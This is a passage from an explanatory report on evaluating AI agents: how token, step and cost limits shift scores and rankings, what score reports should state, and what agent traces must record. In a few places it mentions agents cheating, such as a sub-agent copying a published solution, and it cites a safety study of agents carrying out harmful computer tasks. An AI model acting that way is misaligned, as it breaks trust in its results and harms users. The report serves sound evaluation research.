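| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 86 | 7.3M | 10M | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16M | 30M | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10M | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Scores rose most on FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields. The spread between models was nearly as large as the average gain, so some models benefited much more than others. The FrontierMath result is also imprecise because it covers only 12 problems, so a gain of 11.7 points means about 1.4 more problems solved.

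The small gain on Terminal-Bench understates the effect of a larger budget, because the budget there grew by only 37%. Agents improved almost as much per tenfold increase in budget as they did on FrontierMath. All six models on Terminal-Bench and all ten on the capture-the-flag tasks were still gaining at the cap. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench were close to flat. On SWE-Bench Pro, an extra 14 million tokens per run raised the score by about a third of a percentage point.

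### Why AISI also reports a gain of 25%

A month later, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro. In the June study, the gains on the same benchmarks were 1.3 and 0.3 points, but the two comparisons start from different budgets.

The July comparison starts near the lower end of published limits, such as 10 minutes on Terminal-Bench or 50 turns on SWE-Bench Pro, while the June comparison starts at the upper end, where agents had already achieved most of their eventual successes. The two ranges don't overlap on SWE-Bench Pro, since the June range begins at 16 million tokens.

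The 25% gain for software is also probably a relative increase rather than 25 percentage points. The July article gives a gain of about 22% for mathematics and academic questions, and in the June data the average on FrontierMath rose by 11.7 points to 62.5%, a relative increase of 23%. If the software figure is also relative, it represents about 13 points, since the models finished at around 66% on the two software benchmarks.

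The two results are therefore consistent. A limit of 250 turns on SWE-Bench Pro lets this scaffold achieve almost everything it could with more tokens, but a limit of 50 turns may prevent a good deal of it.

### Longer tasks need more tokens

A fixed limit affects long tasks first because they need more tokens. For each of 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own capture-the-flag tasks, AISI compared the time a skilled person would need with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve it. The relation was roughly a power law:

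tokens needed ∝ (human time)^b, with b between about 0.7 and 1.0

If b is 1, a task that takes a person twice as long needs twice as many tokens. If b is 0.7, it needs about 1.6 times as many. Using the successful run that used the fewest tokens makes it less likely that the pattern merely reflects agents wasting tokens on long tasks.

If b is 1 and a one-hour task takes 1.5 million tokens, a limit of 2.5 million covers tasks of up to an hour and 40 minutes, and a 20-hour task needs 30 million. AISI similarly found that no model completed The Last Ones, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

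In AISI's rough examples, token use rises faster with task length than its formula predicts. The examples give thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person one minute, millions for one hour and billions for one week. With an exponent of 1 or less, token use would grow at most 60-fold between a minute and an hour, which is too little to go from thousands to millions. The exponent may instead describe how human time grows with tokens, but AISI has left the full analysis to a later paper. The data also include only tasks that some agent solved. If the caps prevented agents from solving the tasks that need the most tokens, the true relation is steeper than the measured one.

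The relation may also matter less in other fields. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) studied mathematical programming problems. Tokens per correct answer grew more slowly than human solving time, while the chance of success fell exponentially as human time increased. On those problems, unreliability held models back more than the number of tokens a successful attempt needed, so a larger budget would probably help less.

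### Time horizons from 2 to 14 hours

Evaluators often summarize progress with a *time horizon*, the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model has a given chance of completing. A fixed budget that cuts off the longest tasks also lowers this figure. AISI calculated 80% time horizons for its capture-the-flag tasks at several budgets, using a statistical model that treats runs that used up their tokens as cut off.

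Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the horizon of the best current models from about 2 hours to about 14 hours. The horizon of one recent model rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. In both cases, 20 times the tokens made the horizon six or seven times as long.

Models also seemed to improve faster when given a larger budget. With 2.5 million tokens per task, AISI had estimated that time horizons doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024 onwards. For models released in the year before the July article, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A trend 60% steeper than doubling every 4.7 months would mean doubling about every 2.9 months. These estimates cover only narrow cyber tasks, but a forecaster who relied on the smaller budget would have underestimated both how capable models were at those tasks and how fast they were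 improving.

### Newer models lose more under a fixed limit

The trend is steeper at large budgets because newer models make better use of them. To find out why, McFadyen and colleagues compared models task by task. They counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two runs. For those tasks, they measured how often the model succeeded and how many tokens it wrote before a success. The table gives their estimates of the change from the oldest to the newest model on tasks of average difficulty.

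| Benchmark | Share of tasks within reach | Success rate on tasks within reach | Output tokens per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 points | +61 points | No clear change |
| Capture-the-flag tasks | +49 points | +22 points | −75% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | +25 points | +15 points | −33% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 points | +22 points | No clear change |
| HealthBench | +10 points | No clear change | −49% |
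| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 points | +10 points | −19% |

The last column runs counter to the general pattern. A newer model that solves the same task with a third fewer tokens is less affected by a tight limit on that task. But the newer models also solved tasks that older ones could not, and on FrontierMath, Terminal-Bench and the capture-the-flag tasks, most of this progress was on harder tasks, which tend to need the most tokens. A low limit stops both generations on such tasks, so both score zero and the difference between them is hidden.

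Newer models also gained more from each increase in budget on those three benchmarks, but there was little such trend on the other three. The evidence from FrontierMath is the weakest because it rests on 12 problems that newer models may have seen in training. AISI also cites a more extreme example from MirrorCode, an Epoch AI benchmark in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. A recent model used up to a billion tokens and made progress that earlier models could not, on work that would take an engineer weeks.

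Training produces a similar effect on a much smaller scale. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) compared models before and after training on tasks such as crossing a grid or writing database queries. It gave each model eight attempts per task and varied the number of interactions allowed. The trained models did better than the originals only when the limit was generous.

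A tight limit can make a task impossible for any agent, for example when the shortest path across the grid takes more moves than the limit allows. The researchers therefore calculated the highest possible score at each limit. Even under tight limits, both models scored well below that maximum, so impossible tasks do not explain why they scored the same. The training seems to have improved what the agent does over a longer exchange, which a test with a low limit can't detect.

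### Gains that need more than budget

On some benchmarks, extra tokens helped little, regardless of how new the model was. On HealthBench, all six models stopped improving within 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that larger budgets help most where agents can check their own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. A model answering a medical question has no comparable check. McFadyen and colleagues mention other possible reasons, including a poorly suited scaffold and a grader that fails to reward further improvements.

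Many agents also stopped producing new answers before they ran out of tokens. Without feedback, between 94% and 100% of runs on FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench ended because the agent kept submitting equivalent answers, so a higher cap alone would not have changed most of those runs.

Part of the improvement came from being allowed to submit again. Compared with the first submission alone, repeated submissions raised success rates by the following amounts, averaged over both feedback conditions:

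| Benchmark | Gain from repeated submissions |
|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 17.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 14.4 points |
| HealthBench | 14.2 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 10.4 points |
| FrontierMath | 6.4 points |

On SWE-Bench Pro, letting agents try again raised the score by 14.4 points, while increasing the token limit from 16 to 30 million added only 0.3. Published evaluations that state how many submissions they allow usually allow one. An evaluator who raised the token limit but still allowed one submission could therefore see a much smaller improvement than the curves in the June study suggest.

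Feedback on whether each answer was right made the largest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated submissions added 25.2 points with it and 9.3 without it. A programmer with a good set of tests can give agents this feedback, but someone who asks a question because they don't know the answer can't, so the result without feedback is a better guide to what that person would get.

According to AISI, even with large budgets, newer models performed worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

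## Comparing agents under a shared limit and choosing its size

A shared limit lets evaluators compare agents only on how often they succeed with the same amount of one resource. If two agents get 50 turns per task, and the first solves 60% of the tasks while the second solves 45%, the first makes better use of 50 turns. It may still cost more to run, and it may solve fewer tasks than the second if both get 200 turns.

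### What a shared limit leaves unequal

Agents with the same limit can differ in tokens used per turn, token price, tools and scaffold. The scaffold alone can greatly affect both completion rate and cost. *StateAct* (2026) describes a scaffold for computer tasks that relies on the internal state of programs before turning to screenshots. With this scaffold, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 26.9% of OSWorld 2.0 tasks at about $7.80 per task, compared with 20.6% at about $72 per task in the benchmark's own scaffold.

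The model completed 29 of 108 tasks instead of 22, which could be due to chance. Chance can't explain the ninefold difference in cost. The model also wrote 100,000 tokens per task instead of 224,000, but at $25 per million output tokens, this accounts for only about $3 of the saving per task. Most of the saving probably came from giving the model less input.

The format of an agent's input can change how many steps it needs. In *OSWorld-Human*, Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025) gave one agent a sample task in each of nine applications, first with screenshots alone and then with an added text list of the items on the screen. With the list, the agent's steps rose from 21 to the maximum of 50 on a word-processing task and fell from 49 to 17 on an image-editing task. A limit of 30 steps would have cut off the word-processing task only when the agent had the list, and the image-editing task only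 when it didn't.

Some comparisons don't use a shared limit. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) tested whether agents carry out harmful computer tasks that begin with innocent-looking instructions. It gave open models 20 steps and Claude-based agents 15, because Claude cost more and was better at locating things on the screen. One multi-agent system had up to five coordination turns, with up to five steps for each subtask. A shorter limit can make an agent look safer, because an agent that runs out of steps can't finish the harmful task. The study also measured how often agents went ahead without refusing, which should depend less on the limit.

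### When success curves cross

Suppose Agent A starts editing code almost immediately, while Agent B reads the relevant files first. An evaluator runs both on the same 100 tasks with a high hidden limit and calculates their success rates at lower limits.

| Step limit | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 8% |
| 20 | 42% | 30% |
| 40 | 46% | 55% |
| 80 | 47% | 68% |

Agent A leads by 12 points with a limit of 20 steps, and agent B leads by 21 points with a limit of 80. If both curves are straight between 20 and 40 steps, they cross at about 31. A leaderboard with a 20-step limit and one with an 80-step limit would both be accurate but would rank the agents in opposite orders.

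The ranking can also change with the unit of the limit. Suppose a step costs 2 cents with A and 5 cents with B. For $1, A can take 50 steps and B can take 20, so A solves at least 46% of the tasks and B solves 30%. A is therefore ahead by at least 16 points with a limit of $1, although B was ahead by 9 with a limit of 40 steps. The ranking stays the same at every limit only if one agent's curve is higher at every budget, and it could still change if the limit were set in a different unit.

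The ranking of real agents can also reverse when the step limit changes. In Yutori's copy of the OSWorld-Verified results, CoACT-1, an agent that can write code as well as click, solved about 10 fewer of the 369 tasks than Jedi-7B with o3 at a limit of 15 steps, but about 33 more at 100. Without Jedi-7B, o3 solved about 29 fewer tasks than OpenCUA-A3B, a specialized model, at 15 steps, but about 20 more at 100.

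All these scores come from single runs, so the smaller gaps are uncertain. Jedi-7B's ten-task lead could easily be due to chance, but CoACT-1's lead at 100 steps probably isn't. For o3, the deficit at 15 steps is the more reliable result.

Token budgets can change rankings in the same way. According to *OSWORLD 2.0*, GPT-5.5 levelled off with less than a fifth of the tokens that Opus used, so GPT-5.5 is the better choice for a small budget and Opus for a large one.

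### Limits missing from published results

Readers can't account for crossing curves if they don't know the limit. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 sources (benchmark papers, developers' reports on their models and prominent leaderboards) and found that they often left out limits and other settings.

| Setting | Sources that did not state it |
|---|---|
| Turn limit | 57 of 61 (93%) |
| Spending limit | 57 of 61 (93%) |
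| Time limit | 47 of 61 (77%) |
| Token limit | 42 of 61 (69%) |
| Runs per task | 34 of 61 (56%) |
| Submissions allowed per run | 28 of 61 (46%) |

On SWE-Bench Pro, 17 of the 20 sources stated no limit of any kind. They may have had none to report, but every evaluation has a number of runs per task.

Limits also change over time. According to the review, Epoch AI's token limit on FrontierMath rose from 100,000 to 1 million during 2025. In a chart that combines results from before and after the increase, some of the apparent improvement in newer models may come from the larger limit.

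### Central reruns

One remedy is for the benchmark's designers to run every agent themselves. XLANG Lab moved toward this after finding that teams had set up OSWorld differently and that some had changed tasks to get higher scores. The speed of a team's computers also seemed to affect results. About ten people spent two months working through roughly 300 reported problems, such as websites that had changed and graders that rejected correct answers. The lab then switched evaluation to a cloud service that can run up to 50 copies of the environment at once.

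Developers who want a verified score must arrange for XLANG Lab to run their agent and let the lab publish the agent's code. They can keep access to the underlying model private. Trusted institutions may send their own monitoring data and traces instead. The leaderboard lists each entry's step limit and number of runs, and shows whether the agent could write code or choose among several attempts.

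The step limit still varies within the main list. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, has separate entries for 15, 50 and 100 steps, so a fair comparison requires entries with the same limit. The set of tasks can also vary, because Xie and colleagues let evaluators leave out eight tasks that depend on Google Drive and are hard to set up. An agent that solves 250 of the other tasks scores 69.3% if the evaluator leaves out these eight and 67.8% if the agent attempts them and fails them all.

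Terminal-Bench's leaderboard is stricter about limits. According to the review by McFadyen and colleagues, entrants run each task five times and may not change its time limit. These rules make the scores easier to compare but tie them all to one time budget per task.

### Reporting cost beside accuracy

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) presents a common harness that records the tokens and cost of every run, so readers can compare agents whose runs cost different amounts. It reports 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, at a total cost of about $40,000. Earlier work had tested four or more of these models in the same scaffold on only two of the nine benchmarks.

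For each benchmark, the leaderboard plots accuracy against cost and marks the *Pareto frontier*, the highest accuracy available at each cost. The frontier includes mixtures of agents. If one agent solves 20% of tasks for $10 and another solves 60% for $110, choosing between them at random for each task would solve about 40% for $60 on average. An agent that solves 35% for $60 therefore falls below the frontier.

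Spending more often improved accuracy little or not at all. The most expensive model was on the frontier for only one of the nine benchmarks. On ScienceAgentBench, o4-mini and GPT-5 both scored 30%, but GPT-5 cost about five times as much. On Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on live websites, one agent cost $171 and another $1,577, although their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. Kapoor and colleagues use that pair to show the effect of scaffolds, but the two agents also used different models, so the scaffold may explain only part of the difference in cost.

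The results change when agents are compared by tokens instead of dollars. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier for one of eight benchmarks by cost, but for three by tokens. Prices can also fall quickly, as o3's did when it dropped 80% after release. Publishing token counts lets readers recalculate the cost at current prices.

Even in a common harness, one model name can refer to different models. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replaced a model without changing its name or telling users. Services that resell access to models could also supply versions with different numerical precision under the same name. Kapoor and colleagues did not report response times because running many tasks at once caused delays that ordinary users would not experience.

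### Choosing a limit from pilot runs

To choose a limit, an evaluator can first run a sample of tasks with a far higher step limit than agents should need. Suppose a pilot run has 40 tasks and a limit of 300 steps. The agent solves 24 tasks, taking at most 140 steps on each. It submits wrong answers on ten, all within 120 steps, and loops on the other six until the harness stops it.

A limit of 150 steps would keep all 24 successes and cut off only the six loops. The success curve is a better guide here than a rule that cut-offs must be rare, because the curve stays flat from step 140 to step 300. A 150-step limit would break the rule, since 15% of the runs reach it, but so would any other limit if the agent keeps looping.

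The pilot should include the strongest agents, because they solve long tasks that weaker agents fail at any budget. It should also include slow agents, such as those that send one action per turn. A sample of 40 tasks can easily miss the longest successes, so the final limit needs some margin. Evaluators should repeat the pilot when much better models appear.

If many runs still reach the limit in the full evaluation, the evaluator can continue a random sample of them. Suppose the limit cuts off 60 of 500 runs. The evaluator continues 20 of these with a much larger budget, and eight succeed. The larger budget would then have added about 12% × 40%, or 4.8 points, to the overall score, with a standard error of about 1.3 points. Continuing the sample takes about a third as much compute as continuing all 60 runs, but it works only if the evaluator has saved copies of the runs and the agent hasn't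 rushed its work to fit the original limit.

### Multiples of a reference solution

A limit can also be a multiple of the number of steps in a known solution, so longer tasks are allowed more steps. This is possible for OSWorld because Abhyankar and colleagues wrote human solutions for all 369 tasks. Two computer science students worked from the forum answers or guides behind the tasks where these existed, and otherwise found the steps themselves. They checked each other's work and carried out every solution in the virtual machine to confirm that the grader accepted it.

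The solutions averaged 4.6 actions for image editing and 13.6 for spreadsheets. According to Epoch AI's summary of the analysis, most tasks in the benchmark need fewer than ten actions, but a few need dozens or hundreds. OSWorld's original limit of 15 steps therefore left about ten spare steps on an average image-editing task but only one or two on an average spreadsheet task. A limit of three times the length of the reference solution would be about 14 steps for image editing and 41 for spreadsheets.

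Abhyankar and colleagues also used the solutions to score efficiency. Their Weighted Efficiency Score has one part for successes and one for failures:

WES⁺ = (1/n) Σ r · (t_exp / t_actual)  
WES⁻ = −(1/n) Σ (1 − r) · (t_actual / S)

Here n is the number of tasks, r is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, t_exp is the number of steps in the human solution, t_actual is the number the agent took, and S is the agent's step limit. A success that takes twice as many steps as the human solution earns half a point. The penalty for a failure grows with the number of steps the agent took.

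The study covered 16 agents and found that even the leading ones took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as necessary. This range seems to come from dividing each agent's success rate by its WES⁺. Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5 solved 41.4% of tasks and had a WES⁺ of 28.2%, a ratio of 1.5. InfantAgent solved 35.3% and had a WES⁺ of 13.3%, a ratio of 2.7.

The calculation tends to understate the excess when an agent's efficiency varies. Suppose two tasks each need 10 steps, and an agent takes 10 on one and 40 on the other. It has used 2.5 times the necessary steps, but its average efficiency is (1 + 0.25) / 2, or 0.625, which gives a ratio of only 1 / 0.625, or 1.6.

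WES⁻ has a different problem because its formula divides by the agent's step limit. UI-TARS-1.5 had a limit of 100 steps and scored −0.22, better than the −0.26 of Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5, which had a limit of 50. The scores and success rates imply that an average failure took UI-TARS-1.5 about 38 steps and Agent S2 about 22. UI-TARS-1.5 wasted more steps but got the better score because its limit was higher. Abhyankar and colleagues consider it fairest to use each agent's own limit, but dividing by a common number would avoid this result.

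Human solutions are also an imperfect guide to how many steps an agent needs. Outside the operating system tasks, the students generally avoided scripts, since a typical user wouldn't write one. An agent that can write code may finish a long spreadsheet task in two or three steps, so a limit based on mouse clicks and typing could be far too high. For other agents, the limit may be too low, because a written solution leaves out the exploration needed to find it and any checks along the way. In the runs that Kapoor and colleagues analysed, agents that explicitly checked their results were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. That may simply be because better agents check more often, but a limit should still leave room for checking.

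The length of a reference solution also depends on what counts as a step. Abhyankar and colleagues made a second version of the reference that groups actions a person could perform without looking at the screen again. This grouping reduced the average spreadsheet solution from 13.6 steps to 5.9 and raised Agent S2's ratio from 1.5 to 2.4, although the agent's behavior had not changed. A multiple of the reference length is therefore a reasonable starting point for a step limit, but the evaluator should check it against pilot runs.

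### The budget a user would pay

If the aim is to decide whether an agent is worth using, the limit can reflect what its user would pay. A skilled person who costs $45 an hour would take 1.6 hours to do a typical OSWorld 2.0 task, for a total of $72. One attempt by Opus 4.8 in the benchmark's own scaffold cost about the same, but Opus completed only 20.6% of the tasks, so each completed task cost about $350. With *StateAct*, each completed task cost about $29.

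Most users also have to spend time checking whether the agent succeeded, so a sensible user would set the limit well below the cost of paying a person to do the task, unless failures are rare or easy to spot.

### AISI's minimum informative budget

A low score can mean that a model lacks an ability or that the budget was too small to show it. To tell these apart, AISI is working on a *minimum informative budget*. It plans to find this budget by checking whether a model's reach has stopped rising with more compute. A task is within reach if the model solves it in at least two runs.

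Suppose a model can solve 40 of 100 tasks with 1 million tokens, 58 with 5 million, 60 with 10 million and 60 with 20 million. The minimum informative budget is then about 10 million tokens. A failure with 1 million tokens is weak evidence that the model can't do the task in this scaffold, because the model can solve 20 more tasks with larger budgets. Failure on one of the remaining 40 tasks with 10 million tokens is better evidence.

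Reach is useful for this purpose because it can level off before the success rate does. A larger budget might raise the success rate on the same 60 tasks from 70% to 80% without bringing any new task within reach. AISI plans to report both measures.

The idea has practical problems. More runs give a model more chances to solve a task twice, so reach depends partly on the number of runs. An evaluator also has to test 20 million tokens to learn that 10 million was enough, which saves money only in later evaluations. A budget that is right for one model may be too small for its successor. McFadyen and colleagues recommend using the same protocol and the same wide range of budgets for every model when comparing generations. AISI is also trying to predict results at large budgets from cheaper runs.

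### The case for tight limits

A tight limit lets an evaluator run more tasks, or repeat them more often, for the same money. If an agent succeeds about half the time, $1,000 buys 100 runs at $10 each, which gives the success rate a standard error of 5 percentage points, or 1,000 runs at $1 each, which reduces the standard error to 1.6 points. Cost per run can vary widely in practice. The $40,000 that paid for all 21,730 runs on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard would cover about five passes through OSWorld 2.0 with Opus 4.8 at $72 per task.

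Tight limits can also be more realistic. Abhyankar and colleagues describe an agent that took 12 minutes to change the line spacing of two paragraphs, which most people can do in under 30 seconds. Few users would wait that long, but scores under a generous limit don't reflect the advantage of finishing quickly. Extra effort also doesn't always improve accuracy. Kapoor and colleagues compared lower and higher reasoning settings in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, and accuracy was the same or lower at the higher setting in 21 of them.

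These are good reasons to measure performance on a small budget, but the result doesn't show what the agent can attain with a larger one. If an agent succeeds 50% of the time with $1 and 65% with $10, a thousand $1 runs will give an estimate of about 50%, plus or minus 3 points. More $1 runs will make that estimate more precise but won't move it toward 65%.

The choice between a large and a small budget matters most when testing for dangerous capabilities. McFadyen and colleagues point out that large budgets show what a well-funded group could achieve with a model, while small ones show what people with few resources could do. As prices fall, people with few resources become able to achieve what only well-funded groups could before. A tight limit is therefore suitable for comparing products, but it is a poor way to rule out a capability.

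### One long run or ten short ones

An evaluator with 10 million tokens per task can spend them on one long run or on ten runs of 1 million each. If S(b) is the chance that a run solves a given task within b tokens, and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of k equal runs succeeds with a total budget B is

1 − (1 − S(B/k))^k

Suppose a single run with all 10 million tokens succeeds 60% of the time. Ten runs of 1 million tokens each do better only if each run has at least about a 9% chance of success. If each has a 20% chance, at least one succeeds 89% of the time. If the task always takes 2 million tokens, all ten fail.

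Short runs also get more turns from the same number of tokens, because the model has less history to reread at each turn. In the earlier example of a growing history, ten runs of 50 turns use about 13 million tokens in total. A single run would use that many in about 160 turns.

McFadyen and colleagues compared the two approaches by recalculating scores from their recorded runs. The table gives the average success rates of six models at the largest budget tested, and the total budget at which ten short runs began to do better.

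| Benchmark | Total tokens | One run (pass@1) | Ten runs (pass@10) | Ten runs do better from about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 10M | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5M | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 tokens |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 10M | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5M to 10M tokens |
| FrontierMath | 10M | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9M to 10M tokens |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30M | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23M to 30M tokens |

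Ten short runs helped most on the two benchmarks where agents answer questions without tools. They helped less on the other three, where an agent has to do a lot of work before it can succeed and each new run starts that work over. The benefit was also smaller for newer models on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did better with one long run, although that comparison covers only 12 problems.

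The HealthBench gain is probably too high. A language model grades the answers, and for this analysis a run passed if its best answer scored above 0.38. When McFadyen and colleagues compared the grader with two stronger models, it scored 17% of answers more than 0.2 too high and 18% more than 0.2 too low. They argue that such errors cancel out on average, but pass@10 needs only one of ten runs to pass, so one inflated score can turn a failure into a success. On Humanity's Last Exam, the grader wrongly accepted only one of 2,186 incorrect answers, so grading errors can't explain much of the gain there.

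Pass@10 also assumes that someone can recognize the correct run. Agent S3, one of the systems on OSWorld-Verified, can choose among its own runs. With GPT-5, it solved 62.6% of tasks with one run per task and 69.9% when it chose among ten. The leaderboard lists both entries with a maximum of 100 steps. If that limit applies to each run, the second entry could use up to 1,000 steps per task, ten times the first entry's limit.

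### What a score report should state

A full report of an agent's score would go further than Epoch AI's OSWorld 2.0 entries, described earlier, and include:

- the size and unit of every limit, what counts toward it, and what the agent knew about it
- the share of runs that reached each limit, and how the evaluator scored them
- success rates at several budgets, or the full success curve
- the number of tasks, runs per task and submissions per run, with any feedback the agent received and the rule for choosing among attempts
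- the exact model, provider and date, with the reasoning setting, scaffold and tools
- the average number of steps, tokens and dollars per task, with the prices used

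## What a complete trace records and what is lost when parts are missing

A score report describes how an evaluator set up the runs, and a trace lets readers check what happened in them. Kirgis and colleagues divide a trace into inputs (everything the agent received before it acted), execution (the loop of responses and tool calls) and outputs (the final submission and its grade). Readers can answer some questions with only part of a trace. The execution alone may show whether an agent can use a debugger, but readers also need the instructions to decide whether it cheated.

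### What the agent received

Without the task instructions, a reader of an agent's tool calls may be unable to tell whether the agent cheated. Suppose an agent working on a coding task downloads a finished function, pastes it into the project and passes the tests. A reader who has only the tool calls would probably call this cheating. That would be correct if the instructions forbade downloads, but the calls would look exactly the same if the instructions allowed the agent to reuse code from the internet. Kirgis and colleagues report that missing context of this kind often blocks attempts to analyse traces.

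Collecting the instructions can be difficult because the benchmark supplies the task, the scaffold adds a prompt, and the model provider may add another. In one evaluation that Kirgis and colleagues describe, the benchmark's prompt called for the agent to abstain, while the scaffold's prompt encouraged it to return as much context as possible. If the trace contained only the benchmark's prompt, an agent that followed the scaffold's prompt would appear to have ignored its instructions.

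Tool definitions list the available tools, with a description of each and the arguments it accepts. If the trace omits them, an agent can look clumsy when it lacked a better tool. On OSWorld 2.0, some agents could send only one action per step, and a reader who didn't know this might think they had chosen to work slowly. The trace also needs the starting state of the environment. If a reservation has two bags at the end, a reader can't tell whether the agent added them without knowing how many it had at the start.

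A trace should record the versions and settings that applied during the run, which may differ from those the evaluator requested. Adeniji and colleagues ran nearly all their models at temperature zero, which makes a model's choice of words as predictable as possible. The service they used to access Claude Sonnet 5 had stopped accepting a temperature setting, so the model's main run used the provider's default.

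The model that answers can differ from the one requested, for example when a routing service passes the request to another model. UK AISI's Inspect calculates costs using the prices of the model that answered, if the provider names it. If a trace records only the requested model, a substitution could look like an improvement or a decline in that model.

### One tool call as a record

In the rebooking example, the agent searched for flights on three days in one turn. The record of the Sunday search might look like this:

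```
{
  "id": "call_3",
  "parent": "turn_2",
  "agent": "main",
  "function": "search_direct_flights",
  "arguments": {"from": "SEA", "to": "SFO", "date": "2026-06-14"},
  "raw_result": [{"flight": "F112", "fare": 205}],
  "shortened": null,
  "error": null,
  "started": "10:02:11.4",
  "completed": "10:02:12.1"
}
```

UK AISI's *inspect_ai.event* lists Inspect's equivalents for most of these fields. Inspect records the model's response separately, along with the model's input, settings, token counts and any retries. Leaving out even one field can mislead a reader.

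| Missing field | What a reader might wrongly conclude |
|---|---|
| Identifier | The $260 fare was for Sunday, so the agent chose the wrong day |
| Parent | The agent searched for Monday only after it had seen Sunday's fare |
| Agent | The main agent did work that a sub-agent did |
| Arguments | The search tool failed, when the agent had asked for the wrong airport |
| Raw result | The agent invented a fare that the tool had returned |
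| Error | There were no flights on Sunday, when the search had timed out |
| Times | The model was slow, when the airline's database was |
| Token counts, in the response's record | The run was cheap because it had few calls |

Identifiers matter most when calls run in parallel, because the results can arrive in any order.

A second task in the study by Adeniji and colleagues shows why the raw result matters. Agents answered questions about the energies of molecules by looking up values in a small database and calculating with them. The lookup tool was designed to return a wrong value some of the time. The five models answered 75% to 86% of the questions correctly when the first lookup was correct, but only 2% to 4% when it was wrong. The agents had nothing to check the value against, so the fault lay with the tool. Without the tool's results in the trace, these errors would have looked like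 the models' own.

The tool call that runs may also differ from the one the model requested. Inspect lets a person or another model review a call and change it before it runs, and it records the reviewer's decision together with the changed call. Without that record, the change would look like the agent's own choice.

The harness can also alter the history. The software around Llama 3.1 rejected any history with several tool calls in one turn, so Adeniji and colleagues split such turns into consecutive turns with one call each before sending them back to the model. Someone reading only the history as sent would count more turns than the model took.

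### Results shortened before the agent saw them

Tools often shorten long results so that they don't fill the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can read at once. A tool shortened results this way in the Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite run that ended after 49 answers. Sonthalia and colleagues had asked the agent to judge how relevant the product was to the search query in each of about 2.6 million pairs.

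When the agent opened the file, the reading tool returned only the first 50 kilobytes, which held lines 1 to 49. Below them was a notice that the tool had capped the output, with instructions for continuing from line 50. The agent ignored the notice and treated the 49 lines as the whole job.

How a reader interprets this run depends on which text the trace contains. If it has only the original file, the agent appears to have seen millions of items and stopped after 49. If it has the 49 lines without the notice, the agent's conclusion looks reasonable and the tool looks faulty. If it has the exact text the agent received, the reader can see that the agent overlooked a warning. If the trace also recorded the file's full size, the reader could spot the problem even when a tool gave no warning.

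Inspect records the size of a tool result in bytes before and after shortening. However, its separate record of commands run in the sandbox, the isolated computer where the agent works, keeps only 100 lines of output. A reader who relied on that record might think the agent had invented something that appeared on line 150.

### Calls outside the main conversation

A log that covers only the main agent's conversation can omit a sub-agent's work. The main agent sends a question and receives an answer, which looks like one efficient call. If the sub-agent copied the answer from a published solution, the main agent's trace would not show the copying. Inspect prevents this loss of information by marking where each part of a run begins and ends and giving each part an identifier and a parent. Software can then rebuild the run as a tree and show which agent made each call.

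Calls made by code are easier to miss. In another run by Sonthalia and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol launched a script that labelled thousands of product listings by sending requests to a model one after another. The token budget ran out soon afterwards. A log of only the agent's own tool calls would show the script as a single command, and might leave most of the token use unexplained.

A log of network traffic can fill this gap. Sonthalia and colleagues sent all of the agents' internet traffic through a proxy, an intermediary server that logged each request and blocked websites that held the benchmark's answers. They also counted the script's model requests toward the budget. Calls to tools on the same machine never cross the network, so the tools have to log them.

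### History replaced by a summary

Context compaction shortens a run's history to fit the model's context window. In Inspect, it starts by default when the input reaches 90% of the window. UK AISI's *Compaction* describes several methods. A model can summarize the history, or the software can drop the oldest messages. The software can also delete old reasoning and all but the latest three tool results. Some providers can compress the history themselves.

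Suppose a user tells an agent on turn 5 not to change a configuration file. On turn 60, a summary replaces the history and omits the instruction, and on turn 80 the agent changes the file. If the trace contains only the full history, the agent seems to have ignored an instruction it could still read. If the trace contains only the shortened history, the agent seems to have done nothing wrong. A trace with both versions shows that the summary lost the instruction. The agent still failed, because its scaffold is part of the agent, but a better summary might have prevented the failure.

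OpenAI warns developers that "subtle constraints may vanish" from summaries and tells them to log both the summarization prompts and their outputs. Inspect's compaction changes only what the model reads, so the full history remains available. To know what the agent could still see on turn 80, a reader also needs the exact input for that turn, or at least the summary and when it took effect.

According to Pydantic, a company that makes software for building agents, Anthropic's compaction returns a readable summary, but OpenAI's returns encrypted data that developers can't inspect. When the data is encrypted, a trace can show everything the model had read, but not what information it kept after compaction. Evaluators who need to know what it kept can choose a readable summary instead, although the agent may then perform differently.

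### Reasoning the provider withholds

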